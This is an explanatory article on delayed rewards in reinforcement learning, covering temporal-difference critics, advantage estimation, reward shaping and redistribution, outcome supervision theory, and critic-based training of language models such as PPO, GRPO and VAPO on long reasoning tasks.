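# Delayed feedback in reinforcement learning and the models that predict later outcomes

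## What is delayed feedback, and why use a surrogate for the outcome?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a number that scores how well it did, and adjusts its behavior to get higher scores. Feedback is delayed when the score arrives well after the action that earned it. A chess program learns whether it has won only after the last move, and a hospital may wait years to find out whether a treatment kept its patients alive. Because the program has to keep acting in the meantime, designers often train it on a surrogate, an earlier or learned signal that stands in for the outcome, the later result they care about. A surrogate speeds up learning and sometimes makes it possible, but the program may learn to score well on the surrogate while producing poor outcomes.

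### Basic terms

Suppose someone is growing tomatoes for the first time. Each morning they look at the plants and soil (the state), then water, feed, prune or do nothing (the action). The weight of ripe fruit they pick that day, usually zero, is the reward. Their policy is the rule they use to choose an action based on what they see, such as "water when the top of the soil is dry". In modern systems, the policy is usually a neural network that gives each available action a probability. An episode is one complete run, here a season from planting to first frost. The learner aims to maximise the sum of its rewards, called the return (Liotet, *Delays in Reinforcement Learning*, 2023).

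Many designers count later rewards for less, a practice known as discounting. López and Cruz (2026), in *Can Hindsight Critics Guide Delayed Actors?*, use the standard formula for the return from time t:

R_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

Here r is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.99 per day, a kilogram of tomatoes ninety days away counts as about 400 grams today. If γ is 0.9, it counts as less than a tenth of a gram, so the gardener has almost no reason to plant.

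The ninety days are the horizon, the time or number of steps between an action and the outcome it affects. (Theorists often use the same word for the length of the whole episode.) Besides the wait, a long horizon makes it harder to work out which earlier actions caused the outcome, a problem called credit assignment. If the August crop is poor, the cause could be late planting, a week of overwatering in June, or the weather.

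### Three different delays

People use "delayed reward" for two situations that Liotet separates. The first is a sparse reward. In chess, for example, it is hard to say what a single move is worth, so the designer puts all the reward at the end, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. In the second, each decision has a clear reward of its own, but it arrives days or months later, while the learner is already making other decisions. One can treat a sparse reward as the special case in which every step's reward arrives together at the last step, but the practical problems differ. Sparse rewards make exploration and credit assignment hard. Late rewards mostly slow learning down, and Liotet judges that they usually don't affect final performance. The slowdown still matters when the options go out of date. For example, a streaming service that judges a new show by two months of listening has no such data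 for anything released last week.

With observation delay, the learner sees the state as it was some steps ago but must act on the state as it is now, like a robot steering by an old camera image. *Delay-Adapted Policy Optimization and Improved Regret for Adversarial MDP* (Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Sotnikov, 2023) calls this an inherently different setting from late feedback. It has its own remedies, such as giving the policy a record of its recent actions. From here on, "delay" means delay of the reward.

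Sparse rewards matter more now that developers train language models to work as agents on long tasks. *QwenGyre* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes Alibaba's system for this training. When Qwen 3.6 122B practised building whole software repositories from written specifications, its attempts lasted 1.93 hours on average. Attempts of this kind involve hundreds of exchanges between the model and its environment, and each attempt receives one reward. Another agent, *T1* (2026), trained on terminal tasks that could take 300 or more tool calls each.

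*SERO* (2026) notes that when rewards are this sparse, the final outcome alone shows little about what any one action contributed. In the Alibaba system, every part of an attempt used in training gets the attempt's single score, so a sound early design decision gets the same score as the bug that later spoiled the work. One response is to shorten the task, which helps only if the task still makes sense when it is short. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Kim et al., 2026) compares tasks that have identical decision rules and differ only in how many actions success requires. It finds that models trained on shortened versions generalise better to longer ones.

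### What waiting costs

A subscription service might show each new customer one of two welcome offers and measure whether the customer is still subscribed after 60 days. If it makes 10,000 of these decisions a day, it will have made 600,000 before the first result comes in. After that, results arrive daily, but 600,000 are always outstanding. Even if the outcome took only one day to observe, the service would make 10,000 decisions before seeing a result. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about large platforms in general, where a short delay can span an enormous number of decisions.

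Theorists study the problem in its simplest form, the multi-armed bandit, named after a row of slot machines. The learner repeatedly picks one of several options, each pick earns a reward, and no pick changes the situation for the next. The usual measure of failure is regret, the difference between what the best single option would have earned over the whole period and what the learner did earn:

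R_n = max_a Σ r_t(a) − Σ r_t(a_t)

where both sums run over the n decisions, a_t is the option the learner picked at decision t, and r_t(a) is what option a would have paid then.

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, found that the effect of delay depends on how the rewards are generated. In stochastic problems, each option's rewards are drawn at random from a distribution that never changes. A late result is therefore as informative as an early one, and delay only adds a term to regret. To bound that term, multiply each worse option's gap from the best option by the largest number of its results outstanding at any time, then sum over the worse options. Suppose the two offers keep 30% and 28% of customers, and at most 600,000 results are outstanding for the worse offer. The gap is 0.02, so the service loses at most 0.02 × 600,000 = 12,000 subscribers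 to delay, and this loss occurs only once. Over ten years and 36.5 million decisions, it averages at most about 0.0003 subscribers per decision.

In adversarial problems, the rewards may follow any sequence, as if an opponent had picked them, and the order of events matters. Joulani and colleagues handle this case by running many copies of an ordinary learning algorithm, each of which waits for the result of its last decision before making another. The service would need 600,001 copies, each learning from only one decision in every 600,001. In this case, delay multiplies regret. If regret without delay grows as the square root of the number of decisions, as it commonly does, the factor is √600,001, or about 775.

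Later work shows that delay adds a term to the regret in adversarial bandits too, rather than multiplying it. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues report in *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) that the best achievable regret is known to be of the order of √(KT) + √D, where K is the number of options, T the number of decisions and D the sum of all the delays. With a constant delay, though, D grows in proportion to T, so the delay term keeps growing. For the subscription service, ignoring constant factors, it reaches about 4.7 million after ten years, nearly 400 times the stochastic figure. Schlisselberg and colleagues also improved the stochastic bound, cutting its delay term by a factor of about K. Their learner tries all the options it hasn't ruled out equally often, so it doesn't spend the whole waiting period on a bad one.

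These are worst-case guarantees. Few services have customers whose tastes never change, and few face a true opponent, so the actual loss from delay presumably lies between the two figures. Longer episodes increase the loss. Lancewicki and colleagues cite a lower bound for adversarial problems with many steps per episode, in which the delay term is proportional to the length of the episode, partly because more can be lost in a longer episode.

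### Waiting, measuring something earlier, or predicting

When an outcome arrives late, a designer can wait for it and accept slow learning, or reward something that happens sooner. The designer can also use a model to predict the outcome from what is known so far, and train the policy on the prediction.

*Impatient Bandits* (2023), an earlier paper from the same project at Spotify, compared these choices in simulations with 200 podcast shows and a 60-day outcome. The learner that waited for the full outcome had no feedback to guide its choices for the first 60 days. A learner rewarded when listeners came back the next day did about as well as the predictive method for the first month, then fell behind because next-day returns only partly reflect the 60-day outcome.

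The simple early measure is reasonable, and over a short enough period it may be all a designer needs. But more data can't fix a mismatch between that measure and the later outcome. If the customers who come back the next day aren't the ones who stay for two months, more data on next-day returns will only help optimize the policy for the wrong target.

### Four kinds of surrogate

A critic is a learned model that predicts the return from a given state, and designers use it to judge the policy's actions during training. An experienced gardener makes a similar prediction when judging in June how the season is going. A critic commonly learns by temporal-difference learning, which moves each prediction towards the sum of the reward just received and the prediction for the next state.

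A reward model is also a learned predictor, but it scores outputs, and its score is the reward that the policy maximises. Chatbot developers typically train one on human judgements of which of two answers is better, then use it to score far more answers than people could read.

An early signal is something we can measure before the outcome. Zhang and colleagues give the example of cholesterol, which doctors may track in place of the heart disease that a treatment is meant to prevent. A designer can reward an early signal directly or use several in a statistical forecast of the outcome.

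The last kind of surrogate is an overseer's forecast. A person or another AI system estimates how a proposed action will turn out, and the policy receives that estimate as its reward without waiting for the outcome. A simulator can also produce the estimate by running the action forward in a model of the world.

These categories overlap. Ten thousand forecasts by an overseer can serve as a training set for a reward model, and a forecast based on early signals acts much like a reward model once a policy is trained to maximise it.

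### Correction by real outcomes

A more important distinction, which applies to all four kinds, is whether real outcomes are still used to correct the surrogate while the policy learns from it.

López and Cruz train their critics in the usual way. The target for each prediction includes the reward the environment has just given, and they discard the critics after training and keep only the policy. Suppose a critic in the subscription service predicts that the second offer keeps 36% of customers, when it actually keeps 28% and the first offer keeps 30%. The policy shifts towards the second offer, real results come in at 28%, the prediction falls, and the policy shifts back to the first offer. The error wastes time and loses some customers, but it also leads the policy to collect the data that corrects it.

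Now suppose the 36% comes from a frozen reward model, which is not updated during training. The policy receives 0.36 every time it shows the second offer, and the score is never corrected against actual results. The proxy reward is the score that the policy maximises, and the true reward is the quantity that the score is supposed to measure. If the policy begins by showing the offers equally often, its average proxy reward is 0.33 and its average true reward is 0.29. When it shows the second offer nine times in ten, the proxy reward rises to 0.354 and the true reward falls to 0.282. A designer who sees only the proxy reward would think the policy had improved. A corrected critic helps the policy pursue the true reward, but with a frozen reward model the policy pursues the model's score instead.

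A critic learns from whatever reward it gets, so if that reward is a reward model's score, correction only makes the critic better at predicting the proxy. A critic also doesn't remove the delay, since the subscription service would still wait 60 days for the results that correct its errors. A developer can retrain a frozen reward model on new outcomes or new judgements. Early signals and overseers' forecasts, like a frozen reward model, stay uncorrected unless someone compares them with what eventually happened.

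With a frozen surrogate, much depends on how far the policy has moved from where it started, because enough optimisation can push the true reward down while the proxy still climbs (overoptimisation). The usual measure of that movement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a starting policy π₀ and a trained policy π that choose among a set of actions, it is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) · ln(π(a)/π₀(a))

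with the sum running over the actions. Take the service's move from an even split to one offer in ten of the first kind and nine in ten of the second. The KL divergence is 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5), which is −0.161 + 0.529, or about 0.37. It would be 0 if the policy had not changed, and 0.69 if the service had stopped showing the first offer altogether. Had the starting policy shown the second offer only once in a hundred times, a complete switch to it would have measured 4.6, so the divergence grows large when a policy makes a habit of something it used to do rarely. It is a measure of distance and carries no verdict on the direction. A policy that shows the first offer nine times in ten has also moved 0.37 from the even split, and it keeps more subscribers.

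## How does a critic learn to predict a return that has not arrived?

A new critic's predictions are arbitrary, and training improves them by moving each one part of the way towards a target. If V(s) is the prediction for state s, the update is

V(s) ← V(s) + α·(target − V(s))

where α, the learning rate, is the fraction of the gap that the update closes. The main choice is what to use as the target while the real return is still unknown.

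### Waiting for the return, or using the next prediction

The Monte Carlo method waits until the episode ends and uses the return that followed each state as the target for the critic's prediction at that state. These targets don't depend on any other prediction, so they are correct on average if the policy is fixed.

Temporal-difference (TD) learning, which Richard Sutton set out in a 1988 paper, needs only one more step. The gap between its target (the reward just received plus the discounted next prediction) and the current prediction is the TD error:

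δ_t = r_t + γ·V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

A critic can learn before the return arrives by using a later prediction to correct an earlier one, which researchers call bootstrapping. Similarly, a gardener might predict in June that her plants will yield five kilograms of tomatoes, then predict four after a hailstorm in July. She can lower the June estimate without waiting for the harvest.

Suppose every episode passes through states A, B and C in that order, then ends with a reward of 1. All predictions start at 0, there is no discounting, and the step size α is 0.5. The one-step TD method, TD(0), updates each state's prediction as the episode leaves that state.

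| Episodes completed | Monte Carlo: A, B and C | TD(0): A | TD(0): B | TD(0): C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

In the first episode, Monte Carlo moves every state's prediction halfway to 1. TD(0) changes only C's prediction, because when it updated A and B, the next state's prediction was still 0. In each later episode, the reward affects one more state further back, and each state's first change is smaller than that of the state after it.

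*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proved more generally that if all predictions start at zero and the only reward comes at the end, the first nonzero update to a state i steps before the last state equals α^(i+1) times that reward. For A this is 0.5³ = 0.125, as in the table. For a state 20 steps before the last, it is about one two-millionth of the reward. The paper concludes that when episodes take varying paths, the number of updates TD learning needs grows exponentially with the delay. TD needs far fewer updates on a fixed path, because larger updates soon follow the first tiny one. If we extend the chain above, the prediction for the state 20 steps before the last reaches 0.5 after 41 episodes, while Monte Carlo needs one.

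Monte Carlo looks better here only because every episode ends the same way. Suppose the final reward is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The right prediction for A is 0.5, but each Monte Carlo target is 0 or 1, so with α at 0.5 the prediction keeps fluctuating. TD(0)'s target for A is the prediction for B, which already averages over earlier episodes. If another state also leads to B, episodes that start there improve the prediction for B, and so improve A's target. The difference grows in longer tasks because a Monte Carlo target includes the randomness of every later step, while a TD target includes only that of the next reward and the next prediction.

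The drawback is that A learns any error in B's prediction. Variance is scatter around the average, and bias is a systematic error in the average. Monte Carlo targets have high variance and no bias. TD targets usually have low variance, but they are biased until the critic is accurate.

### Mixing the two

A designer can also wait for n rewards before using a prediction:

G_t^(n) = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + … + γ^(n−1)·r_{t+n−1} + γ^n·V(s_{t+n})

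The method called TD(λ) averages these targets over all n, with weights that shrink by a factor λ, between 0 and 1, for each extra step:

G_t^λ = (1−λ)·(G_t^(1) + λ·G_t^(2) + λ²·G_t^(3) + …)

An n-step return that runs past the end of the episode is the full return, so setting λ to 1 gives Monte Carlo. Setting λ to 0 gives TD(0). With λ at 0.9, the first episode of the chain moves the predictions for A, B and C to 0.405, 0.45 and 0.5, so the prediction for A starts improving right away.

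A program can keep an eligibility trace for each state, a number that rises by 1 when the episode visits the state and is multiplied by γλ at every step. Each new TD error then updates all states in proportion to their traces. Arjona-Medina and colleagues point out that the updates still shrink exponentially with the number of steps between a state and the reward. With no discounting (γ = 1) and λ at 0.9, a state 100 steps before the reward gets less than 0.003% of the update that the last state gets. With λ at 0.99, it gets 37%.

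### How the critic trains the policy

In an actor-critic method, the policy is the actor. After each action, the method adjusts the policy's parameters θ to make that action more likely if it went better than expected, and less likely if it went worse:

θ ← θ + β·Â_t·∇log π_θ(a_t | s_t)

The last factor is the direction in which to change θ so as to raise the log-probability of the action taken, and β is a step size. Â_t estimates the action's advantage,

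A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

where Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. When the subscription service shows its two offers equally often, and they keep 30% and 28% of customers, the average is 29%. The advantages are therefore +0.01 and −0.01. The simplest actor-critic method uses the TD error δ_t as Â_t, so the same number trains both the critic and the policy.

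The critic's prediction appears in two places in δ_t, and errors in the two places have very different effects. The term −V(s_t) is a baseline, a number subtracted from the result before judging the action. Suppose the service waits the full 60 days, scores each customer 1 if they stayed and 0 if they left, and subtracts a baseline b. If the policy has one parameter, the log-odds of showing the first offer, then ∇log π is +0.5 for the first offer and −0.5 for the second. The average update, leaving out the step size, is

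0.5 × 0.5 × (0.30 − b) − 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.28 − b) = 0.005

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) prove in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that subtracting a baseline from the return doesn't change the policy gradient on average, as long as the baseline is fixed before the action is chosen. The probabilities of all actions always sum to 1, so shifting the return by the same amount for every action has no net effect on average.

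A bad baseline makes individual updates noisier. With b at 0.9 instead of the correct 0.29, their variance is about 2.8 times as large, so the service needs about 2.8 times as many customers to estimate the average update equally well. A badly wrong critic can be worse than none, since with no baseline the variance would be only 1.4 times as large as with the correct one.

The other term, γV(s_{t+1}), comes after the action and can differ between actions. Suppose the service scores each customer by a critic's prediction on day 7 instead of waiting 60 days. The critic is right about the first offer but, as in the earlier example, predicts 36% for the second instead of the correct 28%. The average update is now 0.25 × (0.30 − 0.36) = −0.015, so the policy moves towards the worse offer. Schulman and colleagues consider bias more serious than variance, because more data averages out variance,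 while a biased method can settle on a policy that even small changes would improve.

### Generalised advantage estimation

Schulman and colleagues' method lets a designer choose how much to rely on the critic after the action. It adds up later TD errors with shrinking weights:

Â_t = δ_t + (γλ)·δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²·δ_{t+2} + …

When λ is 0, the advantage estimate uses only the first TD error, so it depends heavily on the critic. When λ is 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the actual discounted return minus V(s_t), so the critic serves only as a baseline.

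In the A, B, C chain, the predictions after three episodes of TD(0) are 0.125, 0.5 and 0.875. With those values held fixed, the TD errors in the next episode are 0.375, 0.375 and 0.125. When the errors are added, the predictions at B and C cancel, leaving 0.875, which is the return of 1 minus the prediction of 0.125 at A. The weighted sum is about 0.81 with λ at 0.9 and 0.375 with λ at 0.

Setting the discount factor γ below 1 also reduces variance. If the designer cares about the undiscounted total, however, it adds bias even when the critic is perfect, because it gives later rewards less weight, whereas setting λ below 1 adds bias only when the critic is wrong. Consistent with this, Schulman and colleagues found that the best λ was lower than the best γ.

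"High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation" reports that, in simulation, λ between 0.92 and 0.99 worked best for balancing a pole on a cart, and between 0.96 and 0.99 for teaching a two-legged robot to walk. For a four-legged robot, the paper used γ = 0.995 and λ = 0.96, which gives little weight to TD errors more than about 22 steps ahead, or about a fifth of a second in episodes of up to 20 seconds. Any later effect of an action has to reach the policy through the critic's predictions. The walking robots earned reward at every step for moving forward, so their critics received frequent feedback. Learning to predict returns is harder when the only reward comes at the end, and these values of λ may not suit such tasks.

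Schulman and colleagues update the policy before the critic. If they fitted the critic first and it matched the latest episodes perfectly, every TD error would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from those episodes.

### Adding rewards without changing the best policy

Designers can also deal with a late reward by adding earlier ones by hand, but this is risky. If a designer rewards a robot for each step toward a door but doesn't penalize steps away from it, the robot can get more reward by walking back and forth than by going through the door.

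Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, avoids this. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and replaces each reward with

r̃_t = r_t + γ·Φ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)

If Φ rises towards the door, the robot gains by approaching and, without discounting, loses exactly the same amount by backing away. Over a whole episode, each state's potential enters once with a plus and once with a minus, and the discounting makes the two cancel. Only the potential of the starting state remains:

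Σ γ^l·r̃_{t+l} = Σ γ^l·r_{t+l} − Φ(s_t)

No action can change the potential of the starting state, so shaping lowers every policy's return from that state by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. In an episode that ends, the designer must also set the potential of the final state to zero, or a policy could gain return by ending in a state with a high potential.

This guarantee holds for any Φ, however poor, but it doesn't cover learning speed. The ideal potential is the true value of each state, because an action's whole expected effect then appears in its immediate shaped reward. Designers don't have the true values, but they can use the critic's prediction as Φ, which makes the shaped reward exactly the TD error. Schulman and colleagues use this to interpret their method in a second way, as shaping the rewards with the critic and then discounting them more steeply to reduce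 noise from distant steps.

### Spreading the final return over earlier steps

Unlike shaping, which leaves the original reward at the end of the episode, reward redistribution learns how much each step contributed to that reward and moves that share of it to the step.

In RUDDER, a recurrent neural network reads an episode and predicts the final return after each step. The reward for a step is the change in that prediction. Suppose the network predicts 0.2 at the start of a game and 0.7 once the player picks up a key, and the player then wins, for a return of 1. The first step gets 0.2 and picking up the key gets 0.5. The remaining 0.3, which the network failed to predict, is added at the end. Because the redistributed rewards always add up to the real return, Arjona-Medina and colleagues could prove that redistribution leaves the best policy unchanged even when the network is wrong. If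 the network is right, the expected future reward after every step is zero, so an action can be judged by its average immediate reward alone.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested RUDDER on 52 Atari games against the same learner without reward redistribution. RUDDER learned faster on 32 games and slower on 20. A split at least that uneven would happen about one time in eight if each game were a coin toss, so the overall result is weak. The gains were clearest in games with long delays, such as Bowling, where we would expect the method to help most. They also warn that the network takes time to train, handles very long episodes poorly and can produce spurious rewards.

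A simpler approach fits a reward model r̂(s,a) whose values over an episode add up to the final return. Fitting it exactly means evaluating every step of every episode. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, instead pick K of the episode's T steps at random and scale up their sum. They minimise the average of

(R − (T/K)·Σ r̂(s_t,a_t))²

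where R is the final return and the sum runs over the K chosen steps. On average the scaled sum is correct, but it varies with the choice of steps, and that variation adds a penalty for giving steps very different rewards. With K = 1 the penalty is strongest, and the best solution gives each step an equal share of the return, averaged over all the episodes in which that step appeared. With K = T the penalty disappears.

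Ren and colleagues used 64 steps from episodes of up to 1,000. In simulated robot tasks that revealed the score only at the end, their method generally learned faster than RUDDER and than sharing the return equally among steps, across 30 runs per task. Removing the penalty made results worse in most tasks. One return is very little information for setting a thousand rewards, so many different assignments fit it equally well, and the penalty favours the smoother ones.

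Neighbouring steps often have similar rewards, and a model can use this similarity directly. Xiao and Jiao (2025), in *Likelihood Reward Redistribution*, note that earlier methods typically treat the rewards of different steps as independent. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation*, found significant correlations between successive rewards in several simulated tasks. They model the rewards with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel is a formula that sets how closely the rewards of two steps should agree, based on how similar the steps are.

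The training target for each step is the final return minus the predicted rewards of all the other steps. The prediction for every step is therefore off by the same amount, the error in the episode's total, and the kernel determines how strongly that error corrects each step. If two steps have rewards with a correlation of 0.9 and a third step's reward is unrelated to theirs, then, ignoring noise, the correction has a weight of 0.53 for each of the similar steps and 1 for the third. This keeps a run of near-identical steps from dominating the fit. With no correlations and no noise, the method reduces to ordinary least squares.

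Xiao and Yu's method learned faster than both Ren and colleagues' method and equal sharing on four simulated robot tasks, with five runs each. Xiao and Yu chose tasks where they expected correlations to matter, and the best kernel varied from task to task. The computation grows with the cube of the episode's length, so an episode twice as long takes about eight times as much.

*Latent Reward* (Qu et al., 2025) uses a language model to help assign credit. On some tasks, policies trained this way did better than policies trained on the true step-by-step rewards. This can happen because the rewards that define a task aren't always the easiest to learn from.

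The robot experiments by Ren and colleagues and by Xiao and Yu test redistribution under conditions that favour it. The tasks have a reward at every step, but the agent receives only the total at the end, so the return is a sum of separate contributions. The distance a robot runs is such a sum, but whether a piece of software works is not, because one bug can break it. The learned rewards in both methods also lack RUDDER's final correction. If the model fits the returns badly, the policy can end up maximising the wrong total, though both methods keep refitting the model to real returns from new episodes.

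### What is lost when only the end is scored

Outcome supervision gives a learner one score per episode, while process supervision gives it a score at every step. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) examines how much harder it is to learn from outcome supervision when the learner has a fixed set of past episodes. The learner fits a reward model to the final returns by least squares, then uses that model to score individual steps.

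The answer depends on coverage, which is how well the old data represent what the new policy does. For example, a game might have 20 steps and two buttons, with a state that shows only the step number. If the old policy pressed buttons at random and the new one always presses the same sequence, the old policy produced that sequence about once in a million episodes. At any single step, though, the old policy pressed the same button as the new one half the time, so the new policy makes each of its choices only twice as often as the old one did.

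Many researchers had assumed that outcome supervision depends on the first figure, which grows exponentially with the length of the episode. Jia and colleagues prove that the second is enough. With n episodes of H steps, the error in the predicted return of the new policy is at most of the order of

H^(3/2)·√(C·log(|R|/δ)/n)

where C is the largest step-level ratio (2 in the example), |R| is the number of candidate reward models and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. Keeping the error constant when episodes become twice as long takes about eight times as many of them, which is expensive but far from exponential.

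The result is surprising because a reward model's errors can cancel. The model might overrate early steps and underrate late ones, and still get every total in the old data right. A new policy might then combine the overrated beginnings with endings whose errors don't offset theirs. But if many old episodes passed through the same state, the data join many beginnings to many endings there, and what follows the state doesn't depend on how the episode reached it. If the model's errors on those beginnings varied much, it would have gotten many of the old totals wrong too.

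This argument depends on different episodes passing through the same states. When the state includes the whole history, as it does for a language model whose state is the text so far, episodes that begin differently never reach the same state. Jia and colleagues note that step-level coverage is then no better than coverage of whole sequences, so the result is less reassuring for such models. Coverage must also extend to the policy the learner ends up with, including actions the old policy rarely tried.

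Designers can also produce step scores from outcomes by restarting from a given step many times and recording how often the current policy succeeds. Jia and colleagues prove that advantages computed from these success rates are safe to use as rewards, because their sum over an episode is, on average, the new policy's return minus the old policy's. The success rates themselves are Q-values, which are not safe to use as rewards.

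Consider a two-step problem with two possible approaches. The routine approach succeeds 60% of the time whatever the policy does next. The harder approach always succeeds if the next step is right, but the current policy gets that step right only 10% of the time. With Q-values as rewards, the routine approach earns 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, while the harder approach done correctly earns 0.1 + 1 = 1.1. The learner therefore picks the routine approach and succeeds 60% of the time instead of 100%. Using advantages as rewards avoids this error. If the current policy tries the two approaches equally often, it succeeds 35% of the time, and subtracting this from the first-step Q-values gives advantages of 0.25 for the routine approach and −0.25 for the harder one. The second-step advantages are 0 and 0.9, so the totals are 0.25 and 0.65. They differ by 0.4, which matches the difference in success rates.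 In Jia and colleagues' own example, using Q-values as rewards loses at least a third of the maximum return.

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that gathers its own data. Fitting a reward model to past returns and then exploring according to that model can fail completely, however many episodes the learner runs, because a wrong model can keep leading it to places where the returns don't expose the error. Their algorithm instead chooses the reward model and the value predictions together, favouring the most optimistic pair that still fits the data. If that pair is too optimistic, acting on it produces returns that expose the error.

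With this method, the number of episodes needed to come within ε of the best policy is of the order of

C_cov·d·H³/ε²

ignoring logarithms. Here d measures how complex the candidate functions are, and C_cov is the coverage ratio that the best possible dataset could achieve across all the policies under consideration. This is only about H times the known bound for a learner that sees every step's reward. The guarantee assumes that the candidates include good approximations to the true functions, and the general algorithm involves an optimisation that is too slow for large problems. Chen and colleagues give a simpler version for environments where each action has a predictable effect.

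If no dataset can cover all the policies well, learning can take exponentially many episodes. Chen and colleagues construct a family of two-step tasks in which the learner knows how its actions change the state and has to learn only the rewards, which depend on d unknown numbers. About d²/ε² episodes are enough if the learner sees the reward at each step, but any algorithm that sees only the total needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with d.

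These tasks are hard even though the delay is only one step. Chen and colleagues show that learning from the totals is as hard as a known bandit problem in which nearly every action gives the same reward and only a narrow range gives more. If the learner saw separate rewards for the two steps, it could tell which way to adjust its actions. With only the total, it has to search until it happens on the narrow range.

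## Do critics and step-level scores help language models on long tasks?

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the reward usually arrives after the last token, when a program checks the answer. A solution to a hard mathematics problem can take thousands of tokens, so a critic has to predict from unfinished reasoning whether the answer will be right. Many developers stopped training critics for this work, though some have since resumed.

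### One grade per token, or one per attempt

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which dates from 2017, is an actor-critic method that limits how far each update can move the policy. For every token it computes ρ, the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, and maximises

min(ρ·Â, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·Â)

Here Â is the advantage estimate, the clip function keeps ρ within the stated range, and ε is often 0.2. With that value, if a token had a probability of 0.10 and a positive advantage, raising its probability above 0.12 does not increase the objective. Generalised advantage estimation uses a critic's predictions to compute a separate advantage estimate for each token.

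The critic is expensive, because it is typically as large as the policy, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without one. The policy answers the same question several times, and an attempt with reward r gets the advantage

Â = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Every token in the attempt gets this number. If two of eight attempts are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Tokens in the two correct attempts each get +1.73, and tokens in the other six each get −0.58.

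Using the group's mean reward as a baseline doesn't change the direction of the average update. Over many attempts, a useless paragraph that appears equally often in right and wrong answers gains as much probability as it loses. But the updates are noisy, because one outcome changes the probabilities of thousands of tokens, most of which had little to do with it. Developers often compensate by sampling many more attempts per question than PPO needs, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The model also learns nothing from a group whose attempts all get the same reward. When a model solves a problem 5% of the time, about two-thirds of groups of eight attempts contain no success.

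### Why PPO collapsed on long reasoning

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025), Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics with PPO's usual settings. The model's answers became shorter and worse, and it finished with 5.6% on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 35.8% for GRPO. The researchers traced the failure to two faults in the critic.

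One fault came from starting the critic as a copy of a reward model, which developers commonly do because both models read text and output a number. A reward model learns to score finished answers, and it tends to give unfinished text a low score just because it is unfinished. When it is used as a critic, its predictions therefore rise as the answer goes on, whatever the answer contains, and every TD error is slightly too high. If each error is too high by 0.001 and λ is 0.95, a token far from the end accumulates a false advantage of about 0.02, compared with less than 0.005 for a token five places from the end. This makes early tokens look better than late ones, so the policy learns to write shorter answers.

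The other fault was the value of λ, 0.95, which comes from simulated robots and video games, where rewards arrive throughout an episode. The final reward enters the estimate for a token k places earlier with a weight of λ^k. *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) calculates that at 100 tokens this weight is 0.95^100, or about 0.006. Such a small weight would do little harm if the critic were accurate, because its later predictions would carry the information back. But PPO normally uses the same λ to build the critic's training targets, so early in a long answer the critic learns almost entirely from its own later predictions, which are wrong to begin with.

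Yuan and colleagues' method, VC-PPO, corrects both faults. Before training the policy, they freeze it, let it generate answers, and train the critic on the actual final rewards until its predictions settle. During training, they set λ to 1 for the critic's targets and keep it below 1 for the policy's advantages. Noisy targets are acceptable for the critic because it averages over them, but noise in the advantages slows the policy's learning.

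On the AIME, with a context limit of 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 48.8% and GRPO scored 38.9%. The exam has only 30 questions a year, so that lead amounts to about three questions. Yuan and colleagues also compared VC-PPO at different values of the policy's λ, which is more informative about the critic. Setting λ to 1 reduces the critic to a baseline, and VC-PPO then scored 29.4% with a limit of 8,000 tokens. With λ at 0.99 and the same limit, it scored 41.9%, so the critic's predictions partway through an answer did help.

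VAPO extends this approach by fitting the policy's λ to the length of the answer, l:

λ = 1 − 1/(α·l)

With α at 0.05, the weights on successive TD errors add up to 5% of the answer's length, or 50 tokens for a 1,000-token answer and 500 for a 10,000-token answer. The method scored 60.4% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 50% for DAPO, which has no critic, and 5% for ordinary PPO, all from the same base model. It scored 11% without pretraining the critic and 33% without separate values of λ.

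VAPO also includes changes unrelated to the critic, such as training the model to imitate its own correct answers, which DAPO doesn't do. Without this imitation training, VAPO scored 54%, so the critic may account for only about 4 of the 10 points between the two methods.

### Estimating a step's value by finishing the answer

A developer can also measure how promising an unfinished answer is by letting the policy finish it several times. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, keep the rest of PPO but replace the critic's prediction with the average reward of K continuations:

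V̂(s) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_K) / K

The estimated value of an unfinished response is the average return over K completions sampled from the policy. Sampling them is easy with text, because the policy can resume from any point when given the text so far. Like other Monte Carlo estimates, this one is correct on average for any K. A reasoning step's advantage is the value after the step minus the value before it, and every token in the step gets this advantage.

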